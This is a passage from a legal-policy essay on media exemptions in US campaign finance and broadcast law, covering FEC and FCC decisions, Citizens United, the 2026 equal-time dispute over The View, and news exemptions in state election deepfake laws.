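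Critics call networks like this "pink slime", after a filler made from meat trimmings, because they pad their pages with cheaply produced material. Napoli's earlier research with Asa Royal on Metric Media, the largest conservative network, shows how this padding can mislead. Its sites were close to dormant for long stretches, apart from software-generated stories. After the 2020 election, the number of stories by human writers jumped in states where the result was disputed, and about three-quarters of those stories were about fraud claims. After Congress certified the result, the number fell by 64% to 95%.

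A single visit to such a site would not reveal this. In the Courier case, the FEC cited a handful of articles as evidence of regular, varied output. Napoli argues that the FEC investigated far too little, though not that it reached the wrong answer. More broadly, he objects that the FEC judges form rather than substance, which leaves a loophole for anyone who can imitate the form.

### American Media's payment

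American Media published the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid in print since 1926, and nobody disputed that it was a real press company. In August 2015 its chief executive, David Pecker, met Michael Cohen, a lawyer for Donald Trump's company, and at least one member of Trump's presidential campaign. Pecker offered to help find damaging stories about Trump so that someone could buy them and keep them from being published.

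In August 2016 American Media paid Karen McDougal, a model, $150,000 for her account of an alleged affair with Trump, along with two magazine covers and a series of columns. It paid more than it otherwise would have because Cohen had promised to reimburse it. Pecker then agreed to sell the story rights to a company of Cohen's for $125,000, which would have left American Media paying $25,000 for the covers and columns. He called off the sale in early October, so American Media bore the whole cost.

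The settlement that FEC attorney Baranowicz (2021) sent to American Media's lawyers treats the company's payment to McDougal as an illegal corporate contribution to Trump's campaign. The company agreed to a penalty of $187,500, one and a quarter times the payment.

The exemption failed because of admissions American Media made to federal prosecutors in 2018 in return for not being charged. It admitted that it had never intended to publish the story, that it had acted with agents of the campaign, and that its main purpose was to stop the story from influencing the election. The FEC said it was not deciding what would have happened without those admissions. American Media maintained that publishers have a right to drop stories even after spending heavily on them.

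That right matters to every newspaper, because reporters often cover things that editors decide not to carry, and FEC regulations exempt the cost of "covering or carrying" a story. Without the admissions, the FEC would have had to decide whether this was an ordinary editorial decision or a favour to a candidate. The evidence for that lies in the kind of private conversations that Leval's two-stage inquiry protects, but here a criminal investigation had already revealed them.

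Purpose decided the case against American Media but did not hurt Courier, whose founder had also put hers in writing. The difference is probably that Courier published its stories. When a company buys a story in order to bury it, the FEC has no published version to compare with the company's usual work, so in American Media's case it had little besides purpose to go on.

The FEC's *MUR #7324* records that commissioners voted 6–0 on the payment to McDougal but split 3–3 on a payment to Dino Sajudin and on whether Trump's campaign had knowingly accepted an illegal contribution. The campaign paid no penalty.

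### Complaints against NPR and the *Washington Post*

On 31 October 2024, five days before the presidential election, Trump's campaign filed its *Complaint Against The Washington Post and Harris for President* (2024). The newspaper had bought social media advertisements for articles critical of Trump, and the campaign called this a "dark money corporate campaign" on behalf of Kamala Harris. The *Post* answered that it promoted whichever articles were doing well, to win readers and subscribers, and that stories about the two candidates were among its most popular.

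On the surface, this is what Courier did, since a publisher paid to put election stories in front of people. In the FEC's *Enforcement Priority System Dismissal Report* on the case, the lawyers needed only a few lines to find that the *Post* was a press entity, that the articles were public, and that they resembled its usual reporting. The lawyers did not have to decide whether the paper was telling the truth about its reasons for paying. If the FEC had adopted a purpose test in the Courier case, those reasons would have been the main issue, and a candidate's lawyers would have had grounds to demand the paper's internal messages.

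In a complaint against National Public Radio (NPR), a non-profit broadcaster, Alexander Tomescu, who is affiliated with a conservative legal group called the United States Justice Foundation, alleged that NPR's coverage amounted to campaigning for the Democratic nominee. He also alleged that the Democratic Party controlled NPR because the party's donors, volunteers and agents held sway over a majority of the board. Party control was the one condition that would have changed the result for Courier. In another *Enforcement Priority System Dismissal Report*, the lawyers relied on an earlier finding that no party, committee or candidate owned or operated NPR.

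The commissioners dismissed both matters 4–0 on 24 February 2025. Trainor and Dickerson agreed with the outcome in *Statement of Reasons*, but asked, "If a burden would be too much" for these two companies, "how much more so for the rest of us?" They wanted the same freedom for everyone who publishes.

Tomescu and his allies sued the FEC in June 2025, seeking to have NPR regulated as a political committee, which would require it to name its larger contributors and report its vendors and consultants. The United States Justice Foundation's *Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) shows that the case was still on hold in May 2026 while the judge waited for an appeals court to rule in another dispute.

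### Buying the form

The FEC looks for regular output, hired reporters and articles that anyone can read. A political group can pay for all of these. They were hardly an extra expense for McGowan, because the memo's argument was that news stories persuade voters better than advertisements. In the formula for when relabelling is worthwhile, the cost of qualifying, *c*, is low if a group qualifies by buying something it wanted anyway. Software that writes articles lowers *c* further.

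The argument against the FEC's approach is that it leaves readers with less information. Courier's Virginia site eventually said on its "About" page that Acronym was a part-owner, but requiring registration as a committee would also have made donors' names public, without preventing Courier from publishing anything.

The commissioners who would judge an outlet's purpose are political appointees, and complaints about purpose come mostly from the outlet's opponents. NOTUS's *FEC Unanimously Dismisses Conservative Complaint Against NPR* reported that the dismissal came while President Trump was pressing Congress to cut more than $1 billion from public broadcasting and accusing NPR of "propaganda". The FEC's lawyers could dispose of the complaint quickly because the agency does not examine viewpoint. Brendan Fischer, an election-law specialist quoted in the Campaign Legal Center's *Newsroom or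 PAC?*, called the exemption "the third rail of campaign finance", since neither party wants to decide who is a media entity.

I find the case for restraint convincing on viewpoint and fairly convincing on motive, even though it means a well-funded group like Courier will usually qualify. But it does not excuse the LGIS dismissal. The FEC could have used company records and bank transfers to investigate who owned those newspapers and whether Proft's committee was paying for them, without judging what the papers printed.

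## Citizens United and whether the law may treat the press as a separate class

Courier Newsroom and the *Washington Post* kept the press exemption after their opponents complained. Citizens United, a conservative advocacy group, instead asked the FEC for the exemption in advance, in 2004 and again in 2010, and got opposite answers. Between the two requests, it won the Supreme Court case that carries its name, in which the exemption served as an argument for striking down the rule it limited.

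### The refusal in 2004

In the summer of 2004, Citizens United was planning a documentary of 60 to 80 minutes about John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president, and his running mate, John Edwards. It wanted to buy television time for the film in the last sixty days before the election, and to advertise both the film and a hostile book about Kerry by its president, David Bossie. A 2002 law barred corporations from paying for broadcasts that named a federal candidate so close to an election unless the press exemption applied.

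To show that it was part of the news media, Citizens United pointed to its newsletters, its opinion pieces in newspapers and a radio talk show it had paid for in the 1990s. The commissioners rejected the claim 4–0 in the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2004-30* (2004). They followed the Special Edition case, in which the Supreme Court had compared one publication with a group's usual output. Citizens United had produced only two documentaries since its founding in 1988 and had not paid to broadcast either. It planned to pay stations to carry the new one, and the commissioners thought this made the film look more like an advertisement, because a station would normally pay the film-maker. The claim for the book was even weaker, because Citizens United did not publish, own or distribute it. The group earned a small commission when visitors to its website bought a copy from Amazon, an arrangement it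 shared with more than 900,000 other Amazon partners.

The FEC's chairman, Bradley Smith, voted for the opinion because he thought the courts would read the law that way, but he disliked the result. Smith (2004) objected in *Concurring Statement of Reasons* that a test based on track record and payment is easy for large media companies to pass but hard for small newcomers. He found this ironic because the original ban on corporate spending was meant to limit the power of large corporations. He added that many political magazines never expect to make money.

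In the same year the National Rifle Association (NRA) found an easier way to broadcast before an election by starting NRANews, a daily three-hour programme on a satellite radio network, which according to Shapiro reached about 400,000 subscribers. Wayne LaPierre, who ran the NRA, said, "If you own the news operation, you can say whatever you want." The daily programme gave the NRA the regular output that Citizens United lacked.

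### The majority's argument

Citizens United made *Hillary: The Movie*, a ninety-minute attack on Hillary Clinton, for the 2008 primaries. It wanted to offer the film through video-on-demand and promote it with three short television advertisements. It expected the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to treat this as illegal, so it sued. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down the ban on independent election spending by corporations. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, used the press exemption as evidence against the ban but did not decide whether Citizens United was part of the press.

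Justice Kennedy's first premise was that the right to speak does not depend on who is speaking. He argued that a government that can pick the speakers can control what the public hears. He allowed exceptions for places such as schools, prisons and the armed forces, where some speech would disrupt a government function, but he saw no such function in an election.

Kennedy then turned to the main reason the Court had once given for restricting corporations. Companies build up wealth with the legal advantages of the corporate form, and the amount they can spend has little to do with how many people share their views. He answered that the same is true of the companies that own newspapers and television networks, so anyone who accepts the reason must accept that Congress could restrict newspapers too. He took it as settled that Congress could not. He thought that by exempting the media, Congress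 had come close to admitting that the reason was bad.

The last premise was that the law cannot separate media companies from others in a principled way. Kennedy wrote that no precedent supported such a line and that the internet was blurring it. In his example, a conglomerate that owns both a media business and an unrelated one can use its media business to advance its other interests in an election, while a company with identical interests but no media outlet may not speak. He counted this unequal treatment as a separate reason to strike down the statute.

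Kennedy's premises imply that the ban and the exemption cannot both stand, but not which one should be removed. Congress could have treated everyone equally by repealing the exemption. Kennedy ruled that out because it would have meant censoring newspapers, so the ban had to be struck down.

### The earlier cases and Justice Stevens

In Citizens United, the Court claimed that no precedent supported distinguishing media corporations from other corporations. That claim is hard to reconcile with two of the Court's earlier decisions, which it overruled in whole or in part in the same opinion.

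Michigan barred companies from spending their general funds to support state candidates, but it exempted news, commentary and editorials that a publisher or broadcaster carried in the regular course of its business. The state's Chamber of Commerce, which wanted to run a newspaper advertisement for a candidate, complained that the law treated similar companies differently. The trial judge saw no unequal treatment, because any corporation could start publishing and qualify. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), the Supreme Court majority rejected that reasoning. It said the exemption mostly helped companies already in the media business, even though it was open to all on paper, so Michigan needed a compelling reason for it. The majority found that Michigan had one, because media companies devote their resources to collecting and sharing information, and without the exemption the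 law might have discouraged them from covering elections. The majority held only that Michigan could exempt the press, not that the Constitution required it to.

*McConnell v. FEC* (2003) concerned the 2002 broadcast ban. The ban's opponents, including Citizens United and the NRA, argued that it favoured the press. The Court answered that the ban's exemption for news and commentary was narrow and "wholly consistent with First Amendment principles", and that it did not free media companies from campaign finance law in general.

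Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters in 2010, thought that nobody had silenced Citizens United and that the issue was "how, not if" the group could pay for its electioneering. It had a political action committee, a separate fund for election spending, with millions of dollars in assets that it could have used to show the film at any time. Kennedy replied for the majority that such a committee is a separate association from the company behind it and requires a great deal of paperwork, and he noted that fewer than 2,000 of the country's millions of corporations had one.

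In a brief discussion of the press, Stevens conceded that defining it raises difficult questions, but he thought the Court had no need to answer them because Congress had exempted media corporations and "Citizens United is not a media corporation." In his view, the questions became urgent only if legislatures had to ignore every difference between speakers and treat a local non-profit news outlet exactly like General Motors.

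Stevens made the stronger argument about General Motors, but he offered no test for organisations like Citizens United, which fell between General Motors and the press. Less than five months after the ruling, the FEC found that Citizens United was a press entity.

### What the ruling left in place

Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices upheld the disclosure rules and applied them to *Hillary* and its advertisements, a part of the decision that gets less attention. Anyone who spent more than $10,000 in a year on electioneering communications had to report the amount to the FEC and name certain contributors. Televised advertisements had to state on screen, for at least four seconds, who was responsible for them. The Court upheld this requirement even though two of the group's three advertisements lasted only ten seconds.

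Courts examine disclosure rules less strictly than limits on political speech. A disclosure rule needs only a "substantial relation" to a "sufficiently important" government interest. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court found that voters' interest in knowing who is talking about a candidate was enough. A group can win an exemption if it shows a reasonable probability that its donors would face threats or reprisals, but Citizens United had disclosed its donors for years and could not point to any harassment.

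Kennedy's argument about the press exemption concerned the ban on corporate political spending. The disclosure rules also contained a press exemption, but he did not mention it when he upheld them.

The ban on corporate contributions to federal candidates also survived, so the exemption was still worth having.

### The second request

Two months after the ruling, Citizens United asked the FEC to exempt its films. The commissioners agreed, 4–1, in *Advisory Opinion 2010-08* (2010).

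| | 2004 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Films | Two since 1988 | Fourteen since 2004, and four in production |
| Spending on films | Not discussed | About a quarter of the budget each year, or $3.4 million in 2009 |
| Television | The group would buy airtime | Broadcasters would pay the group, in fees or advertising time |
| Advertisements for the films | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Cost of losing the exemption | No broadcast before the election | Disclosure, and limits on working with candidates |

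The commissioners attributed the new result to the group's much larger output. In the same footnote, however, they wrote that an organisation does not need a record of media work to qualify, and cited Melothé, the company that had not yet broadcast anything. If a record is unnecessary, the group's short record should not have counted against it in 2004. The plan to buy airtime is then the only clear reason for the first refusal.

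The commissioners also did not discuss the group's 2008 DVD giveaway in their analysis, though they listed it among the facts. While Barack Obama was running for president, the group had put free DVDs of *Hype: The Obama Effect* inside five newspapers in Florida, Nevada and Ohio. That looks more like the Special Edition, which went free to a huge new audience, than like an ordinary film release.

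The FEC's *AO 2010-08 Draft A* (2010) exempted Citizens United's films on television, in cinemas and on DVD, along with the advertising for them. A narrower draft issued with it would have exempted the films only on television, because neither the statute nor the regulations mentioned cinemas or DVDs. The commissioners adopted Draft A, so from June Citizens United could promote an exempt film without reporting what it spent, even though the Supreme Court had held in January that the public has an interest in knowing who pays for advertisements like those for *Hillary*.

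The day before the vote, two groups that support campaign finance limits, Democracy 21 and the Campaign Legal Center, had objected in their *Comments on Draft Advisory Opinion 2010-08 (Citizens United)* (2010). They called the request an attempt to get around disclosure rules that Citizens United had just failed to overturn. They also argued that the press entity test had become circular, because the FEC decides whether a group is a press entity by checking whether it does what the press does, so any group that does those things passes. They wanted the FEC to consider what an organisation mainly is. Citizens United spent three-quarters of its budget on non-press activities, and Bossie had described films as "offensive political tools".

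The complaint about circularity is sound, but a group could get around the proposed replacement by setting up a separate company. Citizens United had already done this to produce one of its films, and it owned 75% of the company. Such a company can spend its whole budget on films and pass a test that its parent fails. Acronym later had a similar arrangement with Courier.

Commissioner Steven Walther, the only dissenter, considered how a refusal would affect the group. In *Statement of Commissioner Steven T. Walther* (2010), he explained that he had supported a broad exemption in the past largely because a group without it could not speak at all. Now such a group only had to disclose its spending, so a broad exemption mostly hid information from voters. The principle is good but does not fit every case. A company in Melothé's position, broadcasting from a candidate's headquarters, might still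 have to stop if it lost the exemption, because its spending could be an illegal contribution.

In 2014, Citizens United won a similar dispute with Colorado over a film about the state's politics. Colorado's disclosure law exempted traditional media, and a federal appeals court held in *Citizens United v. Gessler* that the state had not justified treating the group differently. The court left the law in force and extended the exemption to the film.

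### Institution or activity

The First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech, or of the press", and lawyers disagree about what "or of the press" adds. Justice Potter Stewart argued in 1974 that it protects the press as an institution that provides organised scrutiny from outside the government. The legal scholar Sonja West, who has developed this view, defines the press by its functions of gathering newsworthy information, conveying it to the public and checking the government. She keeps the definition narrow because some protections, such as immunity from certain investigations, could not be given to everyone and so can exist only if the law can define who has them. On this view, officials can refuse press status to a group that only publishes, and the Constitution might even require an exemption for those who qualify.

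The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in 2012 that "the press" in the First Amendment meant the technology of printing. His historical evidence suggests that Americans of the founding period saw press freedom as every person's right to publish opinions. Hamilton, Madison and Jay, who wrote the *Federalist Papers*, were not professional journalists, and the newspapers of the time had little in common with modern ones. If Volokh is right, a newspaper company has no better constitutional claim to an exemption than anyone else who publishes.

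McConnell (2013), a law professor and former federal judge, argues in *Reconsidering Citizens United as a Press Clause Case* that the Court reached the right result for the wrong reason. He applies the open reading, under which press freedom covers the activity of publishing and not a particular set of companies. On that reading, Citizens United had the same right to distribute its film about Clinton as the newspaper editor in *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), whom the Court protected after the state prosecuted him over an election-day editorial. In his view, the Court could have decided the case on that basis without casting doubt on every distinction between speakers. The ban on corporate contributions would then have been easier to defend, because giving money to a candidate is not publishing.

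McConnell's argument is narrower than Kennedy's, but it does not help decide who should be exempt from a disclosure rule, because a thirty-second attack advertisement also publishes an opinion to the public. Smith noted the same problem in 2004, writing that the word "commentary" in the exemption, taken literally, would seem to cover all political advertising.

In 1999 the election-law scholar Richard Hasen had seen no justification for the exemption. Shapiro quotes him as saying that it benefits "Rupert Murdoch, defense contractors, Mickey Mouse" and others who could afford a newspaper or a broadcaster. General Electric, a defence contractor, then owned NBC, and Disney owned ABC. Either could have been the conglomerate Kennedy described. Both men thought that owning a media outlet was a poor reason for special treatment, but Kennedy concluded that the law should free other companies from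 the limits, while Hasen wanted the limits to cover media owners too. Hasen's case rests on equality between rich and poor speakers, which the Court has refused since 1976 to accept as a reason for limiting election spending.

West comes closest to offering a test that could decide whether organisations like Citizens United count as press. But officials or judges applying it would have to decide whether a film about Hillary Clinton, who was both a senator and a candidate, was scrutinising the government or campaigning against her.

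### Consequences for AI rules

The same dispute can arise over any news exemption in an AI law. Under an entity test like Alabama's, which depends on whether a website routinely carries news, an advocacy group without such a site can object that the state lets a media company publish a clip that the group may not. That objection is strongest against a prohibition, such as a ban on deceptive deepfakes before an election, and weaker against a labelling rule, because eight justices in Citizens United upheld disclosure rules that exempted the press. But Colorado lost a case over a disclosure law, and courts may be stricter about a label that makes speakers describe their own content than about a notice of who paid.

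If a state loses such a case, the court may strike down the rule, as the Supreme Court did in 2010, or widen the exemption, as the appeals court did in Colorado. Either way, the rule no longer applies to the group that lawmakers meant to cover.

An activity test avoids much of this because it exempts anyone who reports on a deepfake, including a freelancer with a personal account. But the exemption is also much easier to claim. Citizens United had made films for years when the FEC accepted it as a press entity. Under an activity test, a campaign's allies might need only one clip with a presenter talking over it, which would reduce *c* to almost nothing in the formula for when relabelling is worthwhile.

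Walther's reasoning offers a way to choose between these risks. If a rule bans something, wrongly covering a journalist means silencing her, so the exemption should be broad even if some campaigns also escape the ban. If the rule requires only a label, a wrongly covered journalist just has to add a line of text, and one debunking a fake would probably say it was fake anyway. The exemption from a labelling rule can therefore be narrow. Public Citizen's model law requires a disclosure even from exempt publishers, which leaves little room to complain of favouritism.

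A safety law that exempted universities from assessing the risks of their models would also favour one class of organisation, but the legal problem would be milder because American courts usually accept such distinctions in economic regulation if the legislature had a rational basis for them. A company that wanted a court to review the exemption more strictly would first have to persuade it that building or releasing a model is speech.

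## The equal-time rule and who decides what counts as news

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, applies a news exemption for broadcasters that is older than the one in campaign finance law. In 2026 the FCC cast doubt on an exemption that talk shows had relied on for decades, although the statute had not changed. During the same months the FEC, which enforces campaign finance law, could not decide any case about the press exemption.

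Under section 315(a) of the Communications Act of 1934, a station that lets a candidate use its airtime must offer an equal opportunity to every other legally qualified candidate for the same office. This is commonly called the equal-time rule, though rivals can claim only comparable time and placement. The station must record a free appearance in its online political file, and rivals can then request their own time. The rule covers broadcast stations but not cable channels or websites. Terry and Ugland (2026) point out in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* that NBC broke no rule when Kamala Harris made a cameo appearance on *Saturday Night Live* just before the 2024 election, because it gave Donald Trump time as well.

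### Four exemptions

The rule originally had no exemption for news. Lar Daly, a fringe candidate in Chicago, demanded equal time after his rivals appeared in television newscasts, and the FCC agreed with him. AEI's *Resurrecting the Equal Time Rule*, a think-tank defence of the FCC's recent policy, credits his complaint with prompting Congress to exempt news.

In 1959 Congress exempted candidates' appearances from the equal-time rule if they were in a bona fide newscast, a bona fide news interview, a bona fide news documentary (if the candidate is incidental to its subject) or on-the-spot coverage of bona fide news events, such as party conventions. "Bona fide" means genuine, and Congress left the FCC to decide what qualified. In 1960 Congress had to suspend the rule so that John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon could debate on television, because the FCC did not think debates fitted any of the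 four categories. In 1975, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Equal Time Rule*, the FCC decided that debates were news events as long as the sponsor had no connection with the candidates.

For interviews, the FCC asks whether the programme is regularly scheduled, whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, and whether the producers choose content, guests and format for newsworthiness or for partisan purposes, such as helping or harming a candidate. The FEC asks similar questions about regular output and control but, as the Courier Newsroom case showed, has avoided the FCC's question about motive.

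For a long time the purpose test did little work. The FCC refused to exempt Jack Paar's late-night show in 1960, but later rulings mostly went the other way:

| Year | Programme | FCC's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Jack Paar's *Tonight Show* | Not exempt |
| 1984 | Interviews on *Donahue*, a daytime talk show | Exempt |
| 2002 | *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show | Exempt, in a staff letter |
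| 2003 | Howard Stern's radio show | Exempt |
| 2006 | Interviews on *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno* | Exempt |

The 2006 ruling was the hardest of these to reach. Phil Angelides, a candidate for governor of California, complained about 11 stations in the state after his opponent, Arnold Schwarzenegger, appeared on Leno's show. Leno's relationship with Schwarzenegger was a significant part of the complaint. The FCC's staff still found that the producers had used their own news judgement without a partisan motive. They also set aside the Paar decision, which they said rested on an outdated standard.

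In practice, broadcasters decided whether their programmes qualified for the news exemption. The FCC had said in 2003 that stations did not need a formal ruling before relying on it, according to TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank. Broadcast Law Blog describes a common understanding over the past thirty years that a regular talk programme was safe from equal-time claims if the broadcaster controlled it and it often interviewed newsmakers. *All things not so equal*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, quotes an FCC official who was no longer sure what kind of show the rule still affected. That should trouble anyone who thinks the rule is worth having, since a candidate's friends in television could give him a friendly half-hour without having to offer his opponents equal time.

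### The January notice

Brendan Carr, whom President Trump made chairman of the FCC, suggested in September 2025 that *The View* might be breaking the equal-time rule. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, then counted the politicians on late-night shows and found 31 Democrats and no elected Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions* gives this count as background to the FCC's warning. The imbalance is weak evidence that the shows had a partisan purpose, because Republicans may have turned down invitations.

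On 21 January 2026 the Media Bureau of the FCC (2026), the staff office that oversees broadcasting, published guidance for television stations. It said that the 2006 ruling applied only to Leno's programme, which was no longer on the air. The Bureau had seen no evidence that interviews on any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify for the exemption, and said that a programme with partisan motives would not. It encouraged programmes and stations that wanted certainty to ask for a formal ruling.

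This formally repealed nothing, but talk shows that had been able to assume they were exempt until a rival candidate complained now had to assume they were covered until the FCC agreed otherwise. The bureau also played down the 2006 decision as "staff-level" and later referred to the 2002 decision on *The View* as a letter from an FCC staffer, although its own notice was also a staff document that the commissioners had not voted on.

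The effects came within weeks. In February *The View* interviewed James Talarico, a Texas state legislator seeking the Democratic nomination for the US Senate, and booked none of the other candidates in either party's primary, according to the Washington Examiner's *ABC takes FCC to task over equal airtime dispute involving The View*. Stephen Colbert's interview with Talarico went on YouTube, which the rule does not cover, instead of CBS. In *The FCC and the “Equal Opportunities” Rule*, a guide for broadcasters, the communications lawyer Skall (2026) noted that press reports had connected the cancellation of the CBS broadcast with Carr's remarks. On 18 February Carr acknowledged that the FCC was investigating *The View*.

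### ABC's petition and Disney's lawsuit

ABC and KTRK-TV, its Houston station, petitioned the FCC on 7 May to declare *The View* a bona fide news interview programme. In a later filing quoted by Poynter, ABC said that the FCC had "compelled" it to ask, and that nothing relevant about the programme had changed since 2002. ABC said the programme still aired on a regular schedule, under ABC's control, with guests chosen for their newsworthiness. ABC also argued that the equal-time law might not survive a First Amendment challenge today.

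On 22 May the FCC (2026) put both questions to the public. Noveck (2026) reported in *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* that the agency had received more than 77,000 comments by early July, and that ABC claimed "an undeniable majority" supported the show. The number of comments shows how much people cared, but it has little bearing on whether the producers picked guests for partisan reasons, which the FCC has to decide.

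A second dispute, over ABC's station licences, ran alongside this one. On 28 April the FCC had ordered eight ABC stations to apply years early to renew their licences. CBS News reported that the order came a day after Trump called for ABC's parent company, Disney, to fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. In August ABC and Disney sued, calling the early reviews retaliation for their speech. They told the court that only "total capitulation" could end the threat, according to Fortune (2026). The lawsuit did not ask the court to settle the status of *The View*.

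Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the licence reviews on 25 November, writing, "This is not a close case." She found that the speech that had provoked the administration included Kimmel's jokes and critical remarks by the hosts of *The View*. Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that her order is preliminary and that she refused a broader one against "any actions, formal or informal" that would pressure ABC over its editorial choices. The FCC responded that she was wrong on the facts and the law. It does not appear to have ruled on ABC's petition, and her order does not prevent it from ruling against the network.

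Meanwhile, the programme had cut its bookings of candidates since February, according to Tani's *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (2026). By the autumn it had stopped hosting them altogether, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). AliKhan's ruling came 22 days after the election.

### The FCC's case

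The FCC's officials have a stronger argument from the text than their critics tend to admit. The rule lets stations interview any candidate as long as they make room for the others. Michigan Public's *ABC argues Trump administration is trying to chill free speech* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement that the rule "encourages more speech and empowers voters". Stations use public airwaves, and Congress did not want them to use those airwaves to favour one party. It also put "bona fide" in all four exemptions, which the Media Bureau reads as a sign that lawmakers feared broadcasters would stretch them. Earlier rulings depended on the facts of each programme, so a 2002 letter cannot settle whether *The View* is exempt in 2026.

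The Talarico interview also looks like the kind of case the rule is for, because a programme gave national exposure to one candidate in a contested primary and none to his opponents. But he won the primary and then the Senate seat, so producers who judged him the newsworthy candidate could reasonably claim to have been right. A purpose test has to decide whether they booked him to help his campaign or because he was newsworthy, and the booking fits both explanations.

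The FCC told the court in its *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the licence reviews arose from a year-long inquiry into alleged discrimination at Disney, and that the company had given deficient answers. About *The View*, Carr promised to "follow the facts and the law wherever they take us" (Jacobson, *Carr's FCC ABCs*, 2026).

The prediction of more speech has not held up so far. *The View* could have invited Talarico's rivals but stopped inviting candidates instead. That may have been partly a tactic in ABC's fight with the FCC, but it was also the easier way to comply, because in a crowded primary one interview could oblige a station to find time for every opponent who asked.

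The FCC's position is weakest on radio. The equal-time rule also applies to radio stations, and the FCC exempted Howard Stern on the same grounds as the television hosts. *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (Burgett, 2026), a law firm's alert to clients, concluded that the January reasoning would seem to cover radio equally. Yet the bureau addressed its notice to television, and TechFreedom complained that the bureau had encouraged television talk shows, but not radio ones, to seek formal rulings. Terry and Ugland accuse the FCC of enforcing the rule unequally between late-night television and talk radio, where conservative hosts predominate. If partisan purpose disqualifies a programme, the FCC should look for it whatever the hosts' politics. The FCC may have an innocent reason for starting with television, such as its larger audiences, but the January notice did not give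 one.

### An agency without enough votes

The FEC has the opposite problem. To stop one party from using the agency against the other, Congress gave it six commissioners and generally required four votes for important actions, including opening an investigation, imposing a penalty and issuing an advisory opinion.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) lost its quorum at the end of April 2025, after two Republican commissioners had resigned and Trump had fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat. A third Republican left five months later, leaving only two Democrats. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported that the agency had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases by December 2026, and that about a third of them were close to the five-year limit for civil penalties. The FEC lacked a quorum for most of the 2026 midterm campaign. When the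 Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic group, sued over the delay in handling a complaint, the agency responded with its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026).

The Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December 2026 on two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. A committee had advanced them on a party-line vote six days earlier (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). If they join, the FEC will have four members, two from each party, and every important decision will have to be unanimous. The last time it had only four members, they split 2–2 over why the Government Accountability Institute qualified for the press exemption.

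The law is still in force. Garrett (2025), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, notes that a restored commission can still enforce it and that the Justice Department can bring criminal cases in the meantime. So a political group that passed itself off as a newsroom in October 2026 could in theory face a penalty until 2031. But the election would be long over by then, and the group's case would be waiting behind hundreds of others.

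The gap also hurt careful publishers. A start-up like Melothé, which asked permission before broadcasting from a campaign's headquarters, could not get an advisory opinion during those 19 months. It had to drop its plan or risk going ahead without one, while a group that never meant to ask was unaffected.

### Silence as a decision

The FEC and the FCC both left doubtful claims to an exemption unanswered for months, with opposite effects. Delay helps publishers at the FEC because they stay exempt in practice until four commissioners act against them. It hurts talk shows at the FCC because, under the January notice, their exemption is in doubt until officials clear it. ABC filed its petition in May and still had no answer when the election passed.

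In the formula for when relabelling is worthwhile, who decides what counts as news mainly affects p, the chance that someone challenges the label and wins. When the FEC lacks a quorum, p is close to zero.

A good decider does not simply make p as high as possible, because a real news programme makes a similar calculation and can also drop the story. Suppose an interview is worth $50,000 to a network, and the network fears losing $500 million if a dispute with its regulator ends badly (both figures are illustrative). It should cancel the interview if it thinks the chance of that outcome is more than one in ten thousand. An equal-time complaint would normally cost far less, but ABC was also facing the licence reviews, which AliKhan thought were enough to deter a broadcaster "of ordinary firmness".

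An exemption needs a decision-maker for whom p is high when a campaign poses as a newsroom and low when a newsroom does its job. When the FEC lacked a quorum, p was low in both cases. After January, p depended more on whether a programme was on television or radio than on how it chose its guests.

An exemption's decision rules therefore matter as much as its definition, including how many votes are needed, which parties the members come from and what happens if they don't act. A four-vote rule protects outlets from a hostile majority but also lets through front groups posing as news outlets. Staff who can reinterpret a word without a vote can close a loophole in weeks, but they can frighten a genuine outlet just as quickly.

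Courts are harder for a president to control, and AliKhan's ruling shows that they can restrain an agency, but her injunction came nearly seven months after the licence order. Some state laws on election deepfakes copy the "bona fide" wording and leave judges and state officials to interpret it, even though a post may matter for only a few days before the vote.

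## News exemptions in election deepfake laws

Many state election deepfake laws borrow the phrase "bona fide" from the equal-time rule, and most of these laws are less than three years old. Ballotpedia counted 28 states with such laws in January 2026. By June the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted 31, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Of those, 28 required a label, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even if they were labeled. By August courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's laws, leaving 29 in effect, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

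Counts of states with outright bans differ slightly because the laws are hard to classify. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* lists Oregon as a fourth, but the Wyoming Legislature's survey describes Oregon's law as a disclosure rule, and state officials have been enforcing it as one.

States usually require anyone who distributes a realistic fake of a candidate in the 90 days before an election to label it as manipulated or made with AI. Texas's ban lasts 30 days, and Maryland's applies all year. Colorado also requires the file's metadata, the hidden data stored with it, to record which tool made the deepfake and when. In most states the candidate shown can sue whoever paid for the clip, but in Maryland only the state can act.

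### Whom the laws exempt

MultiState reports that state laws typically exempt news organisations, online platforms and satire that a reasonable viewer would recognise as satire. Most states also let broadcasters show deepfakes in bona fide news reports, though often only with a disclaimer, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

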